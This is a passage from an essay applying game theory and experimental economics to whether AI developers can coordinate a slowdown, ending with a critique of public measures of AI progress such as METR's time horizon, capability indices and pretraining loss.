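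People who expect the leader to gain a decisive and permanent advantage might think f is above 1 for AI. If one developer gains exactly what the other loses, f and the threshold are both exactly 1, and developers slow down on private evidence only when they would have slowed down alone.

The elimination from above also requires some level of danger at which a developer would slow whatever its rival did. The model by Roussel and colleagues has such a level for each state. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, neither country would slow if the other accelerated, however great the harm, so the elimination cannot start and racing at every level of danger remains an equilibrium.

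Real developers also differ in how much they gain by pulling ahead. Suppose A still gains 0.4 but B, which is further behind, gains 0.8. With nearly exact readings, the two still switch at almost the same level of danger, because each one's decision depends on the other's, but B's larger gain raises the threshold for both to 0.85. At that level, A is willing to slow down if it thinks B is 25% likely to do the same, while B needs to be 75% sure that A will.

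However, people may not reason this way. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games with unequal players and found that the equal-probability shortcut predicted individual choices better than the full global-game solution. Under the shortcut, A slows down above a danger level of 0.7 and B only above 0.9, so A slows down alone between those levels. Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar region, which they call "Subversion", where the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If Heinemann's result carries over, evidence of moderate danger could lead one developer to slow down alone, which is what the leading developers say they fear.

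Developers can also choose among more than two speeds. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that with any number of players and actions, a single pattern still survives as the errors vanish, but which pattern survives may depend on how the errors are distributed. A precise figure such as 0.7 applies to the simple two-choice game.

Developers also move more than once. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see each other's capabilities and the state of safety perfectly, which is partly why racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate risk. Their model doesn't determine which one occurs. But in their example, a firm with a small lead needs only about a 17% chance that its rival will join in, so a developer using the equal-probability shortcut would be willing to slow first. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) finds an effect in the other direction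 when players can take the risky action in a first stage or wait for a second. The more they value the later payoff, the less willing they are to act in the first stage. A developer therefore has less reason to wait if it could quickly recover its position.

### What developers learn when the race continues

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models a large population that can repeatedly attack a status quo, such as a currency peg or a dictatorship, and that learns more as time passes. The status quo falls if the share of people attacking reaches its strength, θ, which nobody knows exactly. An attacker earns 1 − c if it falls and loses c if it doesn't, where c is now the cost of attacking. Each period, everyone gets fresh private evidence about θ. They can't see how many others have attacked, but they can see whether the status quo is still there.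 For AI, we can think of the race as the status quo and a joint attempt to slow down as the attack.

The first period is an ordinary global game with a single threshold. When evidence is nearly exact, the status quo falls if its strength θ is below 1 − c. If c is 0.6, a status quo with strength 0.5 survives, although it would have fallen if everyone had attacked.

When the status quo survives, everyone learns at the same time that it isn't very weak. Nobody can then be certain that an attack will succeed whatever the others do, so the elimination loses one of its two starting points. After that, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. Another attack becomes possible only if enough new private evidence arrives to outweigh the news of the survival, and even then it may not happen. If people initially thought the status quo was weak, another attack may never become possible.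 Angeletos and colleagues describe alternating phases of "tranquility", when no attack can occur, and "distress", when one can, without any change in the underlying strength. An observer who knew θ might correctly predict whether the status quo would survive, but not when or how often people would attack it. If the players also receive public news, there is always more than one equilibrium.

Something similar happens with two developers that can see each other's choices. Suppose each considers only the current round, and both raced in the first one. Each now knows that the other read less than 0.7. A developer that read 0.69 was close to slowing, but it now thinks its rival is less likely to slow, so it keeps racing. Without new evidence, neither will ever slow. A failed attempt at a joint slowdown might therefore make the next one harder, even if AI were just as dangerous as before. How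 long this effect lasts depends on how quickly new evidence arrives, and evidence about AI acceleration has been arriving fairly quickly.

### How people behave in global games

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't test any of this, because in each round Unsafe development paid more whatever the rival did. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels ran a closer test with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, reported in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) and published as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Each session had 15 people, who chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, with Y drawn at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y required fewer people. In most sessions, a Y of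 50 required 8 of the 15. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each person saw a private number within 10 of it.

People did use thresholds. Among first-time participants, 92% of strategies fitted one and avoided plainly bad choices. For the main version of the game, the values of Y above which the risky option tended to succeed were:

| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
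|---|---|---|
| Best possible for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted, private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed, private information | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed, everyone sees Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

The theory predicted behavior well when the safe option paid 20, but when it paid 50, people took the risk much sooner than predicted. When everyone sees Y, the theory allows almost any threshold between the best possible one and 76, yet groups quickly settled on a clear threshold and mostly kept to it. Showing everyone the same number lowered thresholds by about 2.5 points on average, which is helpful but small given how much shared information matters in the theory.

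Heinemann and colleagues found that in the sessions where everyone saw Y, people behaved as though each of the others had a two-thirds chance of taking the risk, instead of one-half. They warn that they arrived at this figure after seeing the data. If developers were as optimistic about each other as these participants were, the threshold in the two-developer example would fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

Experience also seemed to help. When the safe option paid 20, groups that had already played the version where it paid 50 had thresholds about 5 points lower than groups that had not. One explanation the researchers offer is that the earlier version needed fewer people to cooperate, and succeeding at it made players trust the group more. That would support starting with a modest joint slowdown, but the students made 160 choices over 16 rounds and saw the results after each round, which gave them many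 more chances to build trust than AI developers have.

*Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2021) suggests why it mattered so little whether everyone saw the same number. People may process even a plainly displayed number imprecisely, so that each ends up with something like a private reading of it. Frydman and Nunnari had 300 people play 300 rounds online with randomly changing partners and no feedback. Investing paid 63 points if both players invested and 47 if only one did. Not investing paid a number of points that both could see on the screen. When that number is between 47 and 63, there are two equilibria if both players perceive it perfectly, but a little noise leaves only one, in which players switch from investing to not investing at 55.

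The share of people who invested fell smoothly as the number rose, as it would if they had noisy readings of it. The average estimated threshold was 57.2 in a group that mostly saw numbers close to 55 and 58.5 in a group that saw a much wider range. The second group's choices were far noisier, and its pairs made matching choices 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% in the first. People failed to invest 8.4% of the time when investing was better whatever the other player did, and invested 12.8% of the time when not investing was. In a second experiment, people played against a computer whose rule they knew, which removed most of the doubt about the opponent. From this, Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half the noise in the original game came from imprecise handling of the number itself.

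If they are right, publishing a figure for AI acceleration may produce less common knowledge than hoped, particularly if the figure is far outside anyone's experience. The participants took only about five seconds per round, while a developer would have weeks and a staff of analysts. But a measure of AI acceleration is much harder to interpret than a two-digit number on a screen.

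## Telling doubt about the danger from doubt about what others will do

A developer may keep racing because it isn't sure that AI acceleration is dangerous, or because it isn't sure that its rivals would slow down too. Economists call doubt about the facts fundamental uncertainty, and doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty. Research reduces fundamental uncertainty, but to reduce strategic uncertainty, developers need some assurance about each other, such as a way to verify that rivals have slowed.

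### Two questions to ask about each developer

Two hypothetical questions help identify which doubt keeps a developer from slowing down. Would it slow down if it were certain that the others would? Would it slow down if it were certain of the danger, but no surer than it is now of what the others would do?

Suppose a developer thinks that slowing is worth 0.9 if acceleration is dangerous and nothing if it isn't. As before, a lead is worth 0.4 and falling behind costs 1. If q is the chance that the danger is real and p the chance that the rival slows, the developer slows only when 0.9q is greater than 1 − 0.6p. The four developers below are all racing, for different reasons:

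| Chance danger is real | Chance rival slows | Would slow if sure of rival? | Would slow if sure of danger? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | Yes | Yes | Research or assurance |
| 60% | 10% | Yes | No | Assurance |
| 30% | 50% | No | Yes | Research |
| 30% | 10% | No | No | Research and assurance |

Research gets a developer to slow down only if it confirms the danger. Neither research nor assurance about rivals works on a developer that would race even if it were certain that the danger was real and that its rivals would slow down, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

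The answers may differ between companies. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do suggests that it would answer yes to the question about rivals, and its doubts about pausing alone suggest that it would answer no to the question about danger. If so, it lacks assurance about what its rivals will do. OpenAI's call for a measure of progress suggests that it needs research. But these statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until everyone else does.

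### Why a hundred confirmations may not be enough

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in "The Electronic Mail Game" (1989) that strategic uncertainty can survive when everyone is sure of the facts. In this version, the players are developers A and B, and the probabilities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The value of the danger a developer avoids by slowing is t, which has a 51% chance of being 0 and a 49% chance of being 0.6, and only A finds out which it is.

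If the danger is real, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then chooses whether to slow down. When t is 0.6, a developer should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

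1. **A has sent nothing.** A knows there is no danger, so it races.
2. **B has received nothing.** Either there is no danger or A's first message got lost. B is about 99% sure that there is no danger and that A is racing, so B races.
3. **A has sent one message and heard nothing back.** A knows the danger is real. Either its own message got lost or B's confirmation did. A's message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, at 50.3%, because B could only confirm a message that arrived. If B received nothing, it is racing, so A can be at most 49.7% sure that B will slow. That isn't enough, and A races.
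4. **B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more.** B knows the danger is real and knows that A knows. But there is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation got lost, in which case A has heard nothing back and is racing. B races too.

The same reasoning applies after every further message. After 100 messages, both developers know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers, but they still race. A more reliable connection wouldn't help, because a developer waiting for a reply would still think it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was.

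The argument works only if a developer needs to be more than about 50% sure that its rival will slow, which in this example means t is below about 0.7. The same value of t is the switching threshold for developers with private evidence. If t is higher, a developer could reasonably slow after a single message.

*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic timing and to groups of three or more whose members meet publicly but never all at once. Open meetings between pairs of developers may therefore be a poor substitute for one meeting that everyone attends.

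### How close to common knowledge is close enough

Even a public announcement rarely creates perfect common knowledge, since somebody may have missed it or distrust the evaluator. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, defined a weaker condition that often suffices. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end.

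Monderer and Samet call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. If such an event also makes everyone at least p sure of the fact in question, nobody has to check the endless list of beliefs about beliefs.

Suppose an evaluator announces publicly that t is 0.6, and each developer has an independent 95% chance of hearing and believing it. Whenever both developers believe the announcement, each knows that it does and is 95% sure that the other does too, so the danger is common 95%-belief. If each developer plans to slow when it believes the announcement, slowing is worth 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.55, and racing is worth 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38. Slowing together is therefore an equilibrium, though racing together still is too.

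In the electronic mail game, the danger never becomes common p-belief for any p above 49.7%, however many messages arrive. Therefore, a 5% chance that a rival missed one announcement does much less harm than a 1% chance of losing each message in a long private exchange.

The p that developers need depends on how dangerous AI is. It is two-thirds at t = 0.6 and only one-sixth at t = 0.9. It also becomes harder to reach as the number of developers grows. For example, t might be 0.6 and a slowdown worthless unless everyone joins. If each developer has a 95% chance of believing the announcement, eight developers can coordinate a slowdown because each is 70% sure of all seven others, but with nine that figure drops to 66%, just below the two-thirds they need.

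### What people do with private, shared and public news

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker compared these kinds of knowledge in four experiments with 1,033 people, reported in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). In one scenario, participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns paid off only if a butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only if the price was high enough.

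Some participants learned the price from a messenger and had no reason to think the butcher knew it. Others learned that the butcher knew the price too, or that the butcher also knew the baker would hear it. The rest heard it over a public loudspeaker. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10% of people took the risk with private knowledge, just under half with either kind of shared knowledge, and about 90% with common knowledge.

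This effect is much larger than the one Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels found when they showed everyone the same number, probably because everyone in their private-information sessions knew that the others had seen a similar number. The baker with private knowledge had no idea whether the butcher knew anything. AI developers are probably closer to Heinemann's students, since the leaders of several companies have already said publicly that they are worried. Another public warning might therefore have less effect than the jump from 10% to 90% suggests.

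Nobody can think through endless layers of beliefs about other people's beliefs. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people treat an openly witnessed event as a shortcut for recognizing common knowledge. They asked participants what two characters in a story believed about each other's beliefs. When both characters had openly witnessed an event together, participants were 76% confident about two layers of belief and 73% confident about six. But when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, participants still thought endless layers were justified 23% of the time.

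*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports a similar confusion in experiments with 802 people, who either failed to distinguish many layers of shared knowledge from common knowledge or assumed that their partner would fail to. Real executives might therefore slow down after a few private assurances, although Rubinstein's players never would. This helps if executives at both companies make the same mistake, but if those at only one do, that company slows down alone.

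### When doubt about the danger destroys cooperation by itself

Rubinstein's players are sure of the danger but unsure what the others will do. Cooperation can also fail because people don't know where the danger begins, even if they would otherwise trust each other completely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost didn't affect cooperation, but uncertainty about how much the group had to contribute made it collapse.

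Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten to find out how much uncertainty about a threshold a group could tolerate. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each group member €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a random number from a range centered on 150, with every number equally likely.

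Suppose the range is 145 to 155 and the group is on course for 155. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05, but raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That costs the student €1.50 on average, so holding back isn't worth it. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group is on course for 160, the same choice raises the risk by only 5 percentage points, which costs €0.75, so holding back pays. The students have a coordination problem if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips (15/0.95) and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

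Ten groups played under each condition:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Beyond the dividing line, assurance could not have solved the problem, because even a student who was certain the other nine would do their part earned more by holding back.

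Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. A student who expects to lose between €10 and €20 can plan on €15. If the threshold is known, falling one chip short still causes the catastrophe. In that case, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*.

The students knew how likely each possible threshold was. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports that cooperation suffered even more when players didn't know this. Cooperation also may not recover fully when better information arrives late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had groups of six contribute over ten rounds. Of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120, 90% contributed at least that much, compared with 30% of groups that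 knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the figure to 40%, and one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised it to 70%. With only ten groups per condition, even the rise to 70% was not statistically significant, although the narrower warning significantly increased contributions in the second half.

### How far the climate games apply to AI

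If there is a level of capability beyond which people lose control of AI, nobody knows where it is. Another month of progress adds a little to everyone's risk, while the developer that makes it keeps much of the gain. In this respect AI development resembles the games with an uncertain threshold, and a developer might continue even if it were sure that its rivals would stop.

However, the dividing line depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of months of further progress. If a developer would lose 15 times as much from catastrophe as it would gain from one more month, it will hold back only if that range is shorter than 15 months. If it would lose 1,000 times as much, a range of 80 years would be narrow enough. The cooperation that collapsed in the laboratory might therefore survive among developers who take the risk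 of extinction seriously and count it as their own loss.

The analogy has other weaknesses. AI risk may rise gradually, with no single danger point for research to find. The students' contributions also counted toward a shared total, whereas the most advanced AI developer might cross the danger point alone, however cautious the others were. Developers gain by beating one another and the students did not, which suggests that the experiments make cooperation on AI look easier than it would be. On the other hand, Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single choice without seeing what the others actually gave, but developers can watch one another and respond.

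When uncertainty stays too large, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Research is the better remedy only if it can reduce the uncertainty enough in time.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

Research and assurance both give developers more information, but information about how far along their rivals are can increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds a rival's success, and a team with an enmity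 of 1 considers that as bad as a disaster.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know their rival's capability, even a strong leader skimps on safety if its rival is close behind. The exception is the last row, where knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. In that row, enmity is lower and μ is small, so skimping on safety makes a large difference to who wins.

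In this model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The chance of winning rises with a team's lead at a rate m, called decisiveness. Public information about capabilities leads teams that are far apart to compete less, but it leads teams that are close to cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a lead equal to half the full range of safety choices wins about 95% of the time.

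Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated the size of its arsenal and kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the missile race shows the harm of a false belief at least as clearly as the harm of secrecy.

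Neither model lets the teams agree to slow down or respond to each other's safety choices. When firms can respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress helps sustain pacing. Information about rivals is therefore most useful when developers have time to react, and it is most dangerous when a small, sudden lead could settle the race. Verifying a slowdown without revealing each developer's exact capabilities would reassure developers with less of this risk.

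## Publishing measures of AI progress without causing overreaction

A developer learns something about AI from a public measure of progress, and it also learns what its rivals are looking at. If it wants to move at about their pace, it has a reason to give the measure more weight than its accuracy justifies. When every developer does this, an error in the measure pushes them all in the same direction.

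### How much weight a public figure gets

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this problem. It builds on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. In the model, many people each choose a number, which they want to be close to both the true value and the numbers others choose. For AI, the number could be how much a developer slows down, and the true value could be how much the danger warrants slowing down.

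The weight people place on matching others is r, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees a public signal with precision a, and each person also has a private signal with precision b. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher number means a more accurate signal.) In the model's only equilibrium, the weight on the public signal is

a / (a + b(1 − r))

and the rest goes on the private signal. If r is 0, people weigh the two signals purely by accuracy. As r rises, they lean more on the public one. Nobody is being irrational, because a person who expects others to follow the public signal does better by following it too.

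Morris and Shin measure the loss to the group as the average squared distance between people's choices and the truth. With r at 0.75 and b at 10, the results are:

| Precision of public signal (a) | Weight its accuracy warrants | Weight it gets | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | – | – | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.100 |
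| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.068 |

Publishing the noisiest signal leaves the group a third worse off than publishing nothing. If people gave that signal only the weight its accuracy warrants, the loss would fall to 0.091.

### The dispute over whether this happens in practice

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the paper, argued that the paper supports openness at central banks, although many readers had taken it as an argument against openness. Making a public signal more precise does harm only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than one-eighth. A central bank has far more analysts than any single trader, so its information is unlikely to be less than one-eighth as precise as the trader's.

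The one-eighth rule applies to small improvements in a signal that people already see. Whether to publish a signal at all is a separate decision. Svensson showed that publishing is better than not publishing when a is above b(2r − 1), which is 5 in the example. At a = 3, making the signal more precise helps, but the group would still be better off with no public signal. A public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

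In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points. They noted that the hurdle can be high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, a public signal would need to be at least 90% as precise as the private ones. They also showed that publishing a more accurate estimate can be worse if people's private signals share a mistake. In one version of their example, a central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains part of the shared mistake, or a cruder estimate that doesn't. The best estimate has half the error variance of the cruder one but leads to a larger loss (0.389 versus 0.347). Svensson answered that the best estimate leads to the smaller loss under a more sensible assumption about the bank's data.

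James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original warning is much stronger when the central bank also acts on the economy directly. A government agency that both measured AI acceleration and regulated developers might face a similar problem.

Svensson's argument from expertise is weaker for AI, because a developer knows more about its own acceleration than any public body does. But developers know little about their rivals, so a published figure may still be their best evidence about the industry as a whole. Developers' internal tests and public benchmarks also seem likely to share errors. Both favor tasks that a computer can score, so both may overstate progress on work that is harder to judge.

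### When matching others has real value

In Morris and Shin's model, one person's gain from matching the crowd is another's loss, so the group gains nothing from matching. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show that people overreact to public information only when they want to align their choices more than is good for the group.

In a joint slowdown, matching one another does help developers, since one that slows while its rivals race gives up its position and may achieve little. Suppose three-quarters of the developers' loss comes from differing from one another and one-quarter from missing the truth. They still give the noisy signal in the table's second row a weight of 0.29, but this is now the best weight for them as a group. Publishing the signal lowers their loss from 0.100 to 0.071, and a more precise signal always lowers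 it further.

This is a fairly strong argument for publishing even rough measures of acceleration, but it covers only the developers' losses. If a falsely reassuring figure leads them all to race, their choices match perfectly, yet everyone else shares the danger.

### How a public figure can enable a slowdown or undo one

Developers with only private evidence have a single switching threshold, which was 0.7 in the two-developer example. As Morris and Shin note, this uniqueness depends on private information being accurate enough relative to public information. In the two-developer example, there is only one equilibrium, whatever figure someone publishes, if

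a²(a + b) / (b(a + 2b)) ≤ 2π / (1 − f)²

where f is the gain from pulling ahead. With f at 0.4, the right-hand side is about 17.5. If private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, as before, the condition fails once the public figure's standard deviation drops below about 0.095. A public figure can therefore be only about half as accurate as each developer's own evidence and still bring back several equilibria.

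This happens because an accurate public figure keeps both developers' estimates close to it. Each developer switches from racing to slowing down when its estimate passes a threshold. A threshold below the public figure sustains itself because each developer expects the other's estimate to be above it, and so expects the other to slow down. A threshold above the figure also sustains itself, because each expects the other to race.

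Suppose the danger is 0.6 and an evaluator publishes an estimate of 0.6 that is as accurate as a private reading. The developers could now slow down whenever their combined evidence puts the danger above about 0.4, which makes possible a slowdown that private evidence ruled out. They could also wait until their combined evidence puts it near 1. If the danger is 0.8, private evidence alone would make both developers slow down, but publishing an accurate estimate of 0.8 makes racing an equilibrium as well. An accurate public measure makes expectations about rivals more important, so it should come with some reason for each developer to expect the others to slow down.

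### Telling some people and not others

If the problem is that everyone relies on the same figure, one solution is to show it to fewer people. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that authorities should always release information as precisely as possible, but under certain conditions only to some people. In Morris and Shin's example with a = 1, giving the signal to half the people produces a loss of 0.097, compared with 0.100 if nobody gets it and 0.133 if everybody does. Those who receive it know that many others haven't, so they rely on it less. According to a summary on VoxEU, releasing the signal to everyone is best when it is sufficiently more precise than private signals, and anything that reduces common knowledge works like limiting who receives it.

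Partial publicity, which means releasing a measure to only some people, is a poor fit for a slowdown, which needs common knowledge. It might suit a rough early estimate that would otherwise make investors panic, though a figure that could move markets is hard to keep from spreading.

People may also overreact less than the theory predicts. *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games with strategic complementarities* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2014) found that participants in an experiment gave public signals less weight than the equilibrium predicts, apparently because they reasoned only a few steps ahead about one another. Suppose each person in the example above assumes that the others weigh the signals by accuracy, and responds to that. The noisy signal then gets a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.29, and the loss is 0.095, slightly lower than if nothing were published.

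### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known public measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can work on its own. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that METR's chart helped prompt advocacy for a slowdown, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news.

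METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model attempts each task six times, software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for cheating. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

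Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 test tasks are that long.

Several choices behind the numbers also matter. METR has published some of their effects, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated others by reanalyzing METR's data:

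| Source of error | Effect on 50% time horizons | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Other reasonable curves (recent models) | Up to 35% lower | METR |
| Human times all too long or too short by the usual spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Taking account of failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |

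The trend is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but could not test without more data whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results. But when METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which made progress look about 22% faster even though the models were the same.

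A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The figures don't apply to other kinds of work either. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually.

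### How people over-read the chart

The Opus 4.6 result shows how quickly a noisy figure can spread. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that it turned the mood around the chart "from feverish to panicked". METR's David Rein had tried to discourage this reaction, writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," as quoted by Understanding AI. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours, so the range for Opus 4.6 was compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one.

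People who panicked were right that AI was improving quickly, though the chart couldn't show how quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still concluded that forecasts made in January, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, were much too conservative. Mythos Preview soon passed 16 hours.

A different mistake is to treat time horizons as a measure of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong objection to the extrapolations but a weaker one to METR's own figures, which describe well-specified tasks attempted by people new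 to the project. METR warns that real work is messier and that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

In November, METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

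### Capability indices and training loss

An alternative is to combine many benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This lets it cover more kinds of work than a time horizon can. But the index has no natural unit, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. A score of 149 is better than 140, though the nine-point difference doesn't correspond to hours or anything else outside the index.

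This matters when people use the index to measure acceleration, and the most important example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its central estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. "Twice as fast" here means twice as many points per year, so the comparison depends on a point representing the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

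The choice of trend line also affects the result. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. That is still a substantial acceleration, but a developer deciding whether to slow down might treat it differently from a doubling.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss to help pace development. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower figure is better. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but pointed out that loss misses what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. For example, figures from Kaplan's article, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show that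 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but its AECI score was 137 and o3's was 149. Developers can also shift their loss figures by changing how they train or test a model.

These measures can give conflicting evidence about whether AI is accelerating. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data depart from their earlier trend, while ECI and METR's own index, MCI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, a developer that wants to keep racing can cite whichever measure shows the least acceleration.

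### What to publish beside the headline

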